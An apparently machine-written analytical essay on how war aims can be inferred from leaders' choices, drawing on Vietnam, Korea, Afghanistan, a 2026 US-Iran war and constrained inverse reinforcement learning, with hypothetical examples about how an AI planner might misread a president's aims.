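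The public reaffirmations are weak evidence, since a president who was hiding a plan to withdraw would have made them too. The coup is stronger evidence against such a plan. Helping to replace South Vietnam's government made America more responsible for what came next, and a president about to withdraw probably wouldn't have wanted that.

Selverstone's *The Kennedy Withdrawal* (2022) draws on Kennedy's secret tapes and concludes that the withdrawal plan gave him political cover to continue military assistance while appearing to limit it. McNamara worked out the details, which kept some distance between the plan and the president. McNamara hoped the plan would bring more discipline to the aid program, other officials saw it as leverage over South Vietnam's government, and most of the military did not want it. An AI that treated the announcement as one person's decision would have missed these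 different aims.

Even a perfect account of the planning would not show whether Kennedy wanted to leave Vietnam in any case or only after success was secure. The plan assumed that South Vietnam's army would soon be able to take over the fighting, so he could have endorsed it with either aim. The two aims conflict only if South Vietnam is losing and the president must either send troops or accept defeat. Johnson faced that choice in 1965, after Kennedy's death. A reviewer in the New York Journal of Books regretted that Selverstone's *The Kennedy Withdrawal* doesn't settle what Kennedy would have done. Gelb, who knew the secret record as well as almost anyone, said in 1971 that he did not know either.

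### What the private records settled

Private records were most useful for establishing what presidents knew and expected. They refute the original quagmire account, at least for 1961, by showing that Kennedy's advisers told him plainly that his program was inadequate. They also make it very hard to believe Nixon's claim, maintained until his death in 1994, that the 1972 election had no effect on his Vietnam policy. And they show that Kissinger was prepared to accept South Vietnam's collapse after a year or two, whatever he would have preferred.

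Historians have not settled how much Johnson valued South Vietnam apart from the harm that losing it would do him, whether Nixon would have enforced the 1973 agreement if he had been free to, or what Kennedy would have done in 1965. Each question is about what a president would have chosen under different constraints.

More documents of the same kind may not help much, because officials wrote many of them to persuade other officials. Ellsberg recalled that McNamara's staff wrote memoranda as talking points, knowing they might leak, even when the drafter thought the idea was terrible. One of the Pentagon historians warned that the reasons in widely circulated papers "do not reliably indicate why recommendations were made the way they were." Presidents wrote down the least, since they had no superior to convince.

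Tapes are better evidence, but the people on them mostly discuss the constraints they actually faced. In his memorandum, Humphrey came close to asking Johnson what he would do if leaving Vietnam did him little political harm. Johnson kept Humphrey out of meetings on Vietnam for most of the following year.

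## Do leaders decide what they want by looking at the options they are given?

In the camera experiments, people's choices shifted when researchers added a more expensive model to the list. Presidents also choose from short lists that other people write. If they work out what they want by reading the list, whoever writes it, whether a general or an AI planner, influences the war's aims as well as how it is fought.

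### Objectives first or options first

Presidents and generals often frustrate each other over decisions to use force. In *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, the political scientist Janine Davidson (2013) attributes this more to procedure than to personalities or politics, which outsiders tend to blame. Officers plan in great detail, starting from guidance that civilians are supposed to supply. Presidents want a range of creative options, and Davidson concludes that the military's planning process does not produce them.

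*Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) supports this argument with military doctrine, past crises and the recollections of former officials. Under the doctrine, the president specifies an end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation is over, before detailed planning begins. But a president can't sensibly choose an end state without knowing what each one would require and risk. General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that politicians instinctively want to see options before they "reverse-engineer objectives," whereas officers instinctively want objectives before they develop options. This disagreement goes back at least to the Korean War. Vego recounts that after China entered the war in 1950, the Joint Chiefs and General Douglas MacArthur protested that they needed political objectives before they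 could propose a course of action.

Officers are supposed to offer several courses of action, but Davidson and colleagues report that planners often have time to develop only one fully. They add less detailed "high" and "low" versions of it and hardly consider other end states. The president therefore sees a well-developed plan between two sketchy ones, much like the arrangement that made the middle camera popular, even if nobody meant to manipulate the choice. In a study of the 1991 Gulf War, the political scientists Monten and Bennett found that presidents are powerful when choosing among options, but that bureaucratic politics best explains how the options come about.

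None of this proves that presidents lack aims of their own. Suppose Marn's president values a secure water supply at 10 points, and a secure supply plus a new government in Keld at 16. Her generals estimate that the lives lost, money spent and risk would subtract 3 points if she took the dam and 12 if she took Keld's capital. The dam is better, by 7 points to 4. If the generals find a safer route to the capital that subtracts only 6, the capital is better, by 10 to 7. She would now pursue a different result, although she values both results as she did before.

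So a president with perfectly stable values would also ask for options first, to learn what each would require. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) makes a similar point, that political leaders nearly always need information about costs, risks and the necessary level of commitment. To show that options shape what leaders want, we would need evidence that the president's 10 and 16 had changed. Davidson's evidence is about what presidents ask for and when, so it can't show this.

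### Options A, B and C

On November 1, 1964, two days before the presidential election, the Viet Cong shelled an American air base at Bien Hoa and killed four Americans. President Johnson decided not to retaliate and appointed a working group, chaired by William Bundy of the State Department, to give him alternatives for Vietnam. Bundy and John McNaughton, who four months later put percentages on America's aims, devised three options. The Pentagon Papers volume *Military Pressures Against NVN* traces how the options changed over the month. The options appear here from mildest to harshest.

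| Option | As first drafted | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks; resist negotiations | Could also include limited strikes on North Vietnam |
| C | Bomb the North moderately and gradually; offer to negotiate and accept that America might not get everything | Heavier bombing and a tougher opening position |
| B | Bomb the North heavily until it met American demands, with talks probably starting along the way | Faster, less flexible bombing and longer resistance to talks |

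One member of the group complained that the revised C was little different from B. By the end of the month, all three options included more military pressure on the North and in effect ruled out negotiations in the near future. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a paper from October had listed five options, three of which involved negotiations.

The group narrowed the aims as well. An early draft included fallback aims, such as holding on long enough to strengthen the rest of Asia, and persuading other countries that South Vietnam had fallen for purely local reasons. It also warned that America could not guarantee a non-Communist South Vietnam without risking a major war. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, replied that there was no alternative to holding the country. The final paper still mentioned the fallback aims, but mainly to discuss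 the drawbacks of accepting them, and it left out the warning about a major war.

C was now the middle option, and the group recommended it as less risky than B and more promising than A. (A chronology in the same volume names B as the favorite, but the group clearly favored C in its own evaluation.) The Pentagon Papers historians suggest that the drafters may have made B harsh partly so that their superiors would reject it. Mustin seemed puzzled by B, and pointed out that the Joint Chiefs had not explicitly recommended such inflexible bombing. The historians also give more innocent explanations, including that the drafters wanted to keep B distinct from the toughened C.

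Johnson's senior advisers then changed the proposal again. Most of them preferred some form of C, but Maxwell Taylor, then ambassador to South Vietnam, persuaded them to recommend an expanded A followed by the early stages of C. Somebody also cut a summary of the Joint Chiefs' alternative from the president's paper, so his advisers appeared to agree.

On December 1 Johnson approved the first phase, about a month of slightly increased pressure. He accepted the second phase, a gradual bombing campaign against the North, only in principle and on the condition that South Vietnam's government improved. The new air operations over Laos began with just two missions a week, each with four aircraft.

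The historians conclude that the advisers' compromises prevented "any real Presidential choice among viable options." That is fair about the direction of policy, since every option meant more pressure on North Vietnam. But Johnson still decided how far to go, and he committed to less than either the middle option or his advisers' recommendation.

### McNamara's three courses

By July 1965 Johnson had more to choose from. Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, describe the several proposals that he and his advisers discussed that day as ranging widely. McNamara's own memorandum listed three courses of action. The text in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, which appears to be the version of July 1, gives them as follows:

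1. Withdraw on the best terms available.
2. Keep about 75,000 troops in Vietnam, "playing for the breaks" while America's position probably grew weaker.
3. Expand the war substantially and, at the same time, work to get negotiations started.

McNamara outlined only the third course in detail. In the version he sent on July 20, after a trip to Saigon, he added that withdrawal would almost certainly mean "conditions humiliating the United States." He recommended increasing the force to about 175,000 in 1965, with perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson*. He estimated that about 500 Americans a month might be dying by the end of the year.

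McNamara's preferred course was the most drastic of the three, and Johnson largely followed it. If leaders simply chose the middle option on a list, Johnson would have stayed at 75,000 troops. But he may have had a longer list in mind. *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013) quotes Gelb and Betts, who describe Vietnam policy papers as offering two unacceptable extremes, "humiliating defeat and total war," with the real proposal in between. Compared with an invasion of North Vietnam, McNamara's third course was the moderate one. An observer can't tell whether a leader chose the middle option without knowing which extremes the leader was considering.

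McNamara's list also left out a combination of its first two courses, withdrawing and keeping the same number of troops. George Ball's *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam* proposed keeping troops at their existing level while America looked for a way out. McNamara treated withdrawal as a separate course and described keeping the same number of troops as a way of waiting for better luck. Johnson knew Ball's views, but a president who relied on the list alone would not have seen Ball's plan.

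The July 20 memorandum also opened with an aim, to "create conditions for a favorable outcome" by showing the Communists that the odds were against them, as *McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara* reproduces it. McNamara thus wrote both Johnson's options and a statement of what Johnson was trying to achieve. He would probably not have described his role that way. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* reports that he believed a secretary of defense should only "comment on the military implications."

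Johnson did change one important part of McNamara's proposal, which had combined the escalation with higher taxes and a call-up of the reserves. The historian Aurélie Basha i Novosejt writes that Johnson chose to escalate without committing matching resources, which caused a rift between the two men. She also finds that earlier in the year he had put his domestic program, the Great Society, ahead of fiscal discipline. That priority did not come from McNamara's list of options, and Johnson kept to it when McNamara's recommendation conflicted with it.

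It is less clear whether Johnson was still deciding on the troops. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* from that July, he asks whether any course would serve the national interest better than McNamara's. Ball says he has great apprehensions but will support a decision to go ahead. Johnson may have wanted another option, or he may have wanted his advisers' agreement on the record. The Pentagon historians noticed that a proposal of July 12 already called for 63 more battalions, close to the 61 the military planned to have in Vietnam in 1966. They speculated that officials had fixed the size of the buildup before McNamara left for Saigon.

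### Obama and the 40,000 troops

In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, asked President Barack Obama for 40,000 more troops. The National Interest reports that he presented this as the middle option, between a smaller one of 10,000 to 11,000, mostly to train Afghan forces, and a larger one of 85,000 for a more robust campaign against the insurgency. The request leaked to the press, and the White House felt that its choices had been limited. Obama sent 30,000 troops and said they would begin to leave after 18 months.

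The proposed troop levels went with different purposes, so in choosing a number Obama was partly choosing what the troops would try to achieve. He chose 30,000, which was not on the list, and added a time limit that made it a different plan. He may have wanted a smaller war than McChrystal did. The figures of 40,000 and 85,000 may also have made 30,000 seem modest, or Obama may have feared the political damage of refusing a general whose request was public.

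His advisers knew the trick of surrounding a favored plan with two bad ones. Earlier that year Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer who led a first review of the war, had presented a middle option this way, and the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that everyone recognized it as a stunt. But recognizing the trick isn't enough to escape it. A president who cuts every request by a quarter still lets the general's request determine how many troops he sends. He will send 30,000 if the general asks for 40,000 and 45,000 if the general asks for 60,000.

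Generals can also adjust their requests to the response they expect. A former White House official told the writer Rosa Brooks that planners who need 50,000 troops, and expect the White House to halve every request, will ask for 100,000. If the president then sends 50,000, an outside observer would conclude that he cared about the mission only enough to send half the troops it needed, although he had sent all of them.

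After the White House settled on a total, the Pentagon asked for another 4,500 support troops. Davidson and colleagues recount that Obama said, "I'm done with this!" and that his defense secretary, Robert Gates, came close to resigning over the White House's second-guessing. Obama clearly regarded the total as a firm limit by then. He could have had such a limit in mind before the review, or he could have formed it during the review, as the students in the noise experiment formed a price and then stuck to it.

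### Telling the explanations apart

A leader who picks the middle option may have been influenced by the list, may have preferred that option from the start, or may have told advisers beforehand what to propose. The choice looks the same in each case, so other evidence is needed to tell these explanations apart.

The most direct test would be to change the list of options. Suppose McChrystal had offered 40,000, 85,000 and 150,000 troops. A president who wanted to send about 40,000 would now pick the smallest option, while one who was drawn to the middle would pick 85,000. Nobody can give the same president both lists for the same decision, but researchers could check over many decisions whether a leader's choices depend on the size of an option or its position. They would also need cases in which the advisers' favorite was not in the middle, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a leader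 who trusted the advisers from one who was drawn to the middle. In McNamara's memorandum, the recommended option was not in the middle, and Johnson chose it.

Records from before the options existed can help show that a leader already had a preference. In a May 1964 call, Johnson told Senator Russell that he dreaded sending men to fight and feared the consequences of leaving. A president who felt that way would probably do as little as he could without giving up, and that is roughly what Johnson approved in December. So the step was probably small more because of his own views than because of the working group's list. But the call reveals little about what settlement he would have accepted, and the working group had largely removed that question from the options.

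The changes that leaders make to a proposal are also evidence of what they want, because the list of options can't easily explain a choice that wasn't on it. Johnson withheld final approval for the bombing in 1964 and avoided the tax increase in 1965, and Obama reduced the number of troops and added a deadline. Each change made the war smaller, shorter or less of a burden at home than the advisers had proposed. These changes are better evidence of the presidents' constraints than of their war aims, since a president could make them whatever political result he wanted.

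Advance guidance is the hardest explanation to test, because it leaves few traces. Payne (2023) argues that standard models of civil-military relations explain little about how presidents head off disagreements with the military before they emerge. The Pentagon historians thought the 1964 working group was probably receiving some guidance from the White House, but they could not tell how much this had narrowed the options. Advisers may also guess what a president wants without being told. If they guess wrong and he accepts their proposal anyway, his choice will seem to confirm a preference he never had.

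Johnson had a chance to influence the options in 1964. On November 19, twelve days before his decision, William Bundy explained the three options to him at the White House. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, asked Johnson for guidance on the working group's direction, according to James Thomson's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*. William Bundy had drafted a summary of the options two days before the meeting, and the group revised it afterwards. Comparing the two versions might show whether Johnson's remarks changed his advisers' later recommendations, but the first draft could not be found, according to the Office of the Historian's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*.

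## Why do war aims change once a war is under way?

Leaders choose their aims before they know how a war will go. Clausewitz observed in *On War* that a state's original political views change a great deal during a war and may end up "totally different," because "they are determined by results and probable events." He thought a state should give up an aim once it required more sacrifice than it was worth, so he did not treat such changes as a failing.

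An AI planner would need to know why a president's aim had changed, because its estimate of her values would be out of date only if those values had changed too.

### Five causes of change

Suppose Marn's president went to war for a secure water supply, and six months later she is demanding something else. She may be responding to new information. She might settle for half the valley after bad news, or ask for more than the valley if Keld's army collapses.

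Keld may also have given Marn a new war aim, for example by seizing its only port in the second month. Nobody in Marn had listed the port as a war aim, because Marn already had it, but getting it back could now matter more than the water.

Sunk costs, the losses a leader can't recover whatever she decides, can also change her aims. She may feel that a treaty she would have signed in March would dishonor the 5,000 soldiers who have died since. Their deaths are not in themselves a reason to fight on, but past fighting can make quitting more damaging. John McNaughton thought this had happened in Vietnam, where each new commitment put more of America's reputation at risk. A president who refuses to quit for that reason is trying to avoid a real harm, though she may sound just like one who can't bear to have wasted lives.

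Domestic pressure can constrain her to accept a worse treaty than she wants, but she would return to her old demand if the pressure eased. Finally, her values may have changed. After meeting people who escaped from Keld's prisons, she may care about their freedom in a way she did not before. Even this change could come partly from new information, if she hadn't known how bad the prisons were.

During a war, a leader can change her war aim, which is the result she hopes to get; her route, which is how she hopes to get it; or the ranking of possible results from which she picks an aim. If she replaces bombing with a blockade, she has changed only her route. If she settles for half the valley she set out to take, she has changed her war aim, though perhaps not her ranking.

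### What bargaining theories predict

Many political scientists think of war as a form of bargaining. They reason that fighting is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to war, and whatever stops them from reaching it is a cause of war (Weisiger, *Logics of War*, 2013).

One such cause is disagreement about who would win. Suppose each side values the valley at 100 points and would lose 10 points by fighting on. Marn's president thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, so fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to her, and she will refuse less than 60 percent of the valley. Keld's leader thinks Marn's chance is only 30 percent, so fighting is also worth 60 to Keld, and he will give up no more than 40 percent. They therefore can't agree on a deal. After a month of indecisive battles, both put Marn's chance at 50 percent. Fighting is now worth 40 to each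 side, and both would rather accept any division that gives Marn between 40 and 60 percent than keep fighting. The president's minimum has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, although she values the valley as much as before.

*How Wars End* (Reiter 2010) combines this idea with a second one, that a country may not trust its enemy to keep a peace agreement. Reiter explains to Rorotoko that a government that expects a later surprise attack may ignore the costs of the war and its own doubts about winning, and hold out for total victory. Suppose Marn's president thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Keld will tear up the treaty and retake everything. An offer of half the valley is then worth only 0.2 × 50 = 10 to her, and she would rather fight. She may start to demand a new government in Keld because she wants a treaty that lasts, not because she cares how Keld is governed.

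Weisiger argues that this kind of distrust produces the largest aims and the worst wars. It often arises when a country expects to become weaker relative to a rival and attacks while it still can. A small victory would leave the rival rising, so the attacker needs a big one. He illustrates this with America's two wars with Iraq. In 1991 the United States made no direct attempt to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2003 American leaders feared that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, which only occupation and a change of government could rule out. The comparison is suggestive, but the United States also had a different president in 2003, and the September 11 attacks had happened in between.

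Weisiger also explains how a country's aims can grow because it misreads its enemy. He counts only four wars between states since 1816 in which one side sincerely demanded unconditional surrender, refusing to negotiate even when the costs were high and victory was uncertain. They are the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the European and Pacific wars within the Second World War, and the Iran–Iraq War. In each, he argues, the demand came from a country whose attacker was motivated by fear of decline. The country's leaders knew they had no plans to do what the attacker said it feared, so they concluded that the attacker was aggressive by nature and would break any treaty. Four cases are few, but they show that a belief about the enemy can greatly expand a leader's aims without any change in the leader's values.

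Leaders' war aims can also depend on what they expect to happen to them personally if they lose. Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of the First World War, that some leaders raise their aims when the war goes badly. A ruler who expects prison, exile or death after even a small defeat has little to lose by fighting on, and may need large gains to satisfy people at home. Goemans thought this explained why Germany's leaders wanted more as their prospects worsened. A program that assumed bad news always lowers demands would have made the wrong prediction about them.

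These theories have better evidence about how wars end than about what leaders wanted. Weisiger finds that wars which follow large shifts in relative power tend to be unusually destructive and hard to settle. But his statistics measure deaths, duration and spending, not aims, and he uses shifts before the war as a stand-in for the future shifts that leaders feared. He examines aims directly only in his case studies. Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, became more willing to negotiate after repeated defeats, while Hitler kept his aims despite his own defeats. Both cases fit the theory, because an attacker should hold out only while it thinks a big enough victory is possible, and this makes the theory hard to refute with any single case.

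### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950. Within days Secretary of State Dean Acheson said America was fighting solely to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. By October American troops were advancing through North Korea, and the United Nations had endorsed a unified, independent and democratic Korea. Then China entered the war and drove the American troops back. By the spring of 1951 President Harry Truman's official policy was to seek a settlement near the old border and pursue unification only by political means.

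On September 11, Truman approved a policy paper allowing operations north of the border, when North Korean troops still had his forces penned into a corner of the peninsula. General Douglas MacArthur landed at Inchon on September 15. The usual account is that the landing made Truman more ambitious, which would be a straightforward response to new information, but the timing doesn't quite fit. Reiter asks why Truman decided to pursue the conquest of North Korea before the fighting had turned in his favor.

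Distrust better explains the timing. Restoring the border would have left North Korea's government in place and free to rebuild its army for another invasion. However, Truman's advisers already knew about the plan for Inchon and may have expected it to work. The policy also allowed the advance only if neither the Soviet Union nor China sent in major forces. Truman may therefore have decided in advance what he would do after a victory.

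New information explains the retreat from unification much better than distrust does. China's intervention made the North much harder to conquer and a wider war much more likely. If distrust alone had shaped Truman's aims, we would expect him to have kept pursuing unification, because North Korea was no more trustworthy in 1951 than in 1950. In the end, America protected the South by keeping troops there and signing a defense treaty instead.

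Truman's war aim changed twice, not just his means of reaching it, because a unified Korea and a restored border are different political results. His ranking of those results may have stayed the same. The United States had supported a unified Korea at the United Nations since 1947, and Truman could have preferred unification to the old border, and the old border to a Communist South, throughout. An AI would have been wrong by October if it had treated Acheson's statement in June as the most Truman wanted, and wrong by spring if it had treated the October advance as proof of what he would insist on.

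The war went on for two years after the front stopped moving, largely because of an issue that the war itself had created. Truman refused to send Chinese and North Korean prisoners home against their will. Nobody could have listed this as an aim in June 1950, when there were no prisoners. Stanley, in *Ending the Korean War*, argues that wars can get "stuck" because of leaders' preferences, poor information or entrapment in earlier commitments, and that it often takes a change in the governing coalition to end them. Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman in January 1953, Stalin died in March, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. This fits her argument, although the war's accumulated toll was also pushing both sides toward a settlement. If she is right, a country's aims sometimes change because a different person is choosing them, and an AI that had learned Truman's aims perfectly would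 still have had to learn Eisenhower's.

### The 2026 war with Iran

There is no private record yet of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, so the evidence is almost entirely stated aims and visible choices. President Donald Trump expected the war to last four to five weeks. Scribner's (2026) *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* collects many of his later statements, and NOTUS's *Trump Keeps Moving the Goalposts on His War With Iran* covers the first week day by day.

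| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 28 | Trump says the objective is to eliminate "imminent threats" from Iran |
| March 2 | He lists four objectives: destroy Iran's missiles and its capacity to make them, destroy its navy, ensure it never gets a nuclear weapon, and stop it arming, funding and directing armed groups abroad |
| March 5–6 | He says he must be involved in choosing Iran's next leader, and demands "unconditional surrender" |
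| April 7 | He says America has met all its military objectives and is close to a peace agreement |
| June 17 | The two countries sign a memorandum to end hostilities, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and hold 60 days of nuclear talks |
| July 8 | Trump says he no longer wants to deal with Iran: "it's over" |
| August 19 | He announces a campaign of "economic warfare and isolation" |
| November 9–12 | He says he is keeping "the status quo," then that America does not need a deal |
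| December 1 | He says America is no longer looking for an agreement |

### Were the goals clear?

A White House official told NOTUS that the administration had "clearly outlined" its goals, and named the same four that Trump had listed on March 2. This defense is stronger than critics usually allow, because much of the confusion in the first week was about why America had attacked, not what it was trying to achieve. On March 3, for example, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would have retaliated against American forces. That was a reason for the timing of the attack, and it is compatible with all four goals. Tabatabai writes in *Trump's Shifting Objectives in Iran and How the War Could End* that the stated objectives changed before and during the war, but that the administration later settled on a set largely about Iran's military capabilities.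 Drones appeared in only some versions of the objectives.

But a list of capabilities to destroy consists mostly of military objectives, such as sinking a navy, rather than political ones. The list did not specify what relationship with Iran should follow or when America could stop. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that wars should be judged by their political objectives, and that by July this one had not brought the regime's collapse, its capitulation or a decisive loss of military capability. This is a strong criticism of the war's results but weaker evidence about its aims, because it treats the fall of the regime as one of the central expectations behind the war, and a leader can expect or hope for a result without fighting for it.

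### Choosing Iran's next leader

On March 2, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said this was not a "regime-change war." Three days later, after the assassination of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, Trump said he had to be involved in choosing a successor, as he had been with Delcy Rodríguez in Venezuela. The next day he said there would be no deal without unconditional surrender and the selection of acceptable leaders. By April he was negotiating with the government he had wanted to replace, or at least put under a leader of his choosing.

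Here the stated aim itself changed, growing in the first week of March and shrinking again within about a month. A friendlier government in Tehran is a different political result from an Iran without missiles. It is less clear that Trump's ranking of possible outcomes changed. He had talked in January about intervening to protect Iranian protesters, so he may have liked the idea of new leadership all along and mentioned it when Khamenei's death seemed to put it within reach. Or he may have formed the wish only when the opportunity appeared, just as a leader can discover a larger aim by looking at a list of options.

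Trump's demand for surrender was not sincere in Weisiger's sense, since Trump did not stand by it when the war proved long and costly. Weisiger notes that leaders often vow never to negotiate and then do. Trump's side had also attacked first, while in all four of Weisiger's cases the side under attack made the demand.

### The Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about 20 percent of the world's oil, was open to all shipping when the war began. Iran then closed it. ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) reports that reopening the strait was not one of Trump's original objectives but had become a prime goal by August.

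Iran created this new war aim, but Trump's preferences probably did not change. He would surely have preferred an open strait on March 2 as well. People rarely list the things they already have when they say what they want. An AI planner that took the four objectives as a complete account of Trump's aims would have given no weight to keeping the strait open, and might have recommended a plan that destroyed Iran's navy while making a closure more likely.

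Trump later went further, suggesting that the strait might become American territory and that America could charge ships a toll. On November 12 he gave "we've got their Strait!" as one reason not to need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). If he meant these remarks, his aim changed again, from reopening the strait to owning it, and this time a prior wish for free passage does not explain the change. But he has also offered to end the American blockade of Iran's ports in a deal that reopened the strait, which suggests that he mainly saw control of it as something to bargain with. Weisiger notes that countries often seize valuable things during a war, and that leaders are much more willing to trade them away when the war is not about those things.

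Iran's aims seem to have grown as well. Chatham House reports that its prewar red lines on uranium enrichment and missiles barely changed, but that it added control of the strait to them. Iran has since set seven conditions, including an end to sanctions, the withdrawal of American forces from the region and compensation for war damage. The demand for compensation could arise only after the war had caused damage. Iran seems to have added control of the strait because it had learned how much a closure could harm its enemies.

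### From the memorandum to the "status quo"

Between April and August, Trump moved from bombing to talks, signed the memorandum, abandoned it, threatened more bombing and turned to economic pressure. He mostly changed his methods rather than his aims, since both the memorandum and the economic campaign were supposed to lead to a nuclear agreement and an open strait. His attitude to a deal changed more often. On July 24, two weeks after saying that dealing with Iran was over, he called a deal the "smarter strategy." *Trump indicates US won't seek MOU extension after expiration* (Brest, 2026) reported on August 17 that he did not expect to renew the memorandum, but ten days later his press secretary said that the pressure would continue until Iran came to the table "in a meaningful way." An AI that inferred Trump's aims from his attitude to a deal would have reversed its conclusions several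 times that summer without good reason.

The events of November are harder to classify. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress on November 3, and Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day, "The reason we lost is the war." Before the election, Trump threatened quick, intense strikes. Afterwards he said an attack seemed "quite unlikely" and that Gulf Arab allies preferred the status quo, according to NPR's *What's Trump's strategy now with Iran?* (2026). The status quo included a blockade, occasional exchanges of fire and about 65 percent less commercial traffic through the strait than before the war.

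The timing suggests that domestic pressure mattered, but other constraints had tightened too. American stocks of key weapons were running low by August, and U.S. Central Command put the cost of the war at $47.1 billion by mid-October. Rubio gave a more hopeful reason for holding back, saying that sanctions were already working. If he was right, Trump had changed his method again and was waiting for Iran to run out of money. If the real reason was Congress or the cost, Trump had lowered his aim, at least for the time being, to something he could achieve within those limits. Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone in February would have thought this result justified the war. On November 4 Trump said he would "do it again." He had an obvious reason to defend his decision, but his statement gives no sign that he now values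 the results differently.

Trump's remarks about a deal also kept changing. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on talks on November 9, the same day Iran's security chief dismissed reports of talks as fake news. Three days later Trump said America didn't need a deal. On December 1 he said he was not looking for one "in any way, shape, or form," according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026). He may have changed his aim from a settlement to indefinite containment, or he may have been bargaining, since negotiators who want better terms often say they are ready to walk away.

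The two sides' public demands moved apart over nine months of fighting, when they should have moved closer if each side learns from fighting what it can get. A possible reason, on Weisiger's account, is that a low-level standoff reveals less than intense fighting does, and more slowly. A blockade gives both sides slow and ambiguous evidence. The administration can read Iran's economic distress as a sign that pressure is working, while Iran's leaders can read their own survival as a sign that it isn't. According to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), Iranian officials said on December 1 that they had "clear, specific" plans to force an end to the blockade, and warned that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would.

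### The aim that stayed the same

Trump has said throughout the war that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. This is arguably the most stable of his stated aims. He kept it through the change from bombing to diplomacy and then to economic pressure, and previous presidents shared it.

Trump's ultimate aim has varied less than the terms he would accept as achieving it. On May 29 he said that the United States would retrieve Iran's enriched uranium, about 970 pounds, and destroy it in coordination with Iran and international inspectors. Under the June memorandum, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and reaffirm that it would not build a weapon, with many details left for later talks. His ultimate aim was the same in both months, but his operational aim had become more modest. A planner would need to know whether Trump thought dilution was nearly as good as removal or merely the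 best he could get.

By December neither looked likely. Experts told the Associated Press that seizing the uranium without Iran's permission would be dangerous and would take a sizable force of American troops. Sanctions do not remove the uranium either. On November 13 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran probably keeps much of its enriched uranium, and asked for access. The Arms Control Association says it is unclear how Trump plans to deal with this risk without an agreement. He may be relying on the threat of another attack, in which case only his method has changed. Or the aim may now matter less to him than avoiding a return to full-scale war, even though he still states it in the same words.

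## Can an AI tell a leader's aims from the constraints by watching choices?

The dispute over whether Lyndon Johnson fought in Vietnam because of what he wanted or what he feared is an example of a general problem, inferring aims from choices, that computer scientists and economists have studied for decades. They can say fairly precisely when a person's choices reveal the reward function behind them, and when many reward functions fit those choices equally well.

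### Two presidents who make the same choice

Suppose Marn's army has retaken the dam. The president can withdraw, hold the ground she has, or escalate by marching on Keld's capital. She could be either of two people. President X wants to replace Keld's government, but Marn's parliament has forbidden the army to cross the border. President Y is allowed to cross it but thinks the gains from marching wouldn't justify the losses.

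| | Withdraw | Hold | Escalate | Free to escalate? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President X | 0 | 5 | 8 | No | Hold |
| President Y | 0 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Hold |

If parliament lifts the ban, X marches on the capital and Y stays at the dam. An AI planner that had mistaken one for the other would keep planning to defend the dam for X, or start planning an invasion that Y doesn't want.

The AI could also explain X's choice without any ban, by subtracting a penalty from her score for escalating. With a penalty below 3 she would still escalate, at 3 she is indifferent between escalating and holding, and above 3 she holds. A penalty of 5 gives her the scores 0, 5 and 3, the same as Y's. The penalty might stand for the risk that Keld's patron enters the war, which is a constraint, or for X's distaste for conquest, which is part of what she wants.

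The difference matters to a planner mainly if the ban might end or the planner might find a way around it. Otherwise, X would always act like Y.

### Treating a limit as a price

The same substitution works in much larger problems, with many situations and decisions spread over time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who seeks the highest total reward while keeping certain costs, such as money or casualties, below fixed limits on average. They prove that, under two conditions, this person behaves exactly like someone who has no limits and a different reward function:

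altered reward = original reward − price × amount of the limited cost that the action incurs

The price is roughly what the person would gain if the limit were slightly looser, and it is zero for a limit that makes no difference to them. There are two conditions. The person must be able to satisfy the limits with some room to spare, and a single pattern of behavior must be best, which rules out ties like the one X faces when the penalty is exactly 3.

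An AI could therefore ignore the limits, learn the altered reward and still predict the person's behavior. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the altered reward may give wrong predictions once the limits change. Their example has two unnamed actions, and its numbers also fit a border war.

Suppose Keld shells Marn's lines every week, and each time Marn's president either ignores it or shells back. Shelling back is worth 2 points more to her, but she doesn't always choose the better option. Assume the standard model of noisy choice, in which the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* (about 2.72) raised to the difference in their points. Without outside limits, she would shell back 88 percent of the time. But an ally supplies her ammunition on condition that she shells back at most 75 percent of the time, so she shells back exactly that often.

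An AI that doesn't know about the ally's condition would infer from odds of 3 to 1 that shelling back is worth only 1.1 points more to her. An AI that knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1 points, because a president who valued shelling back at 2 or 20 points more would also stop at 75 percent.

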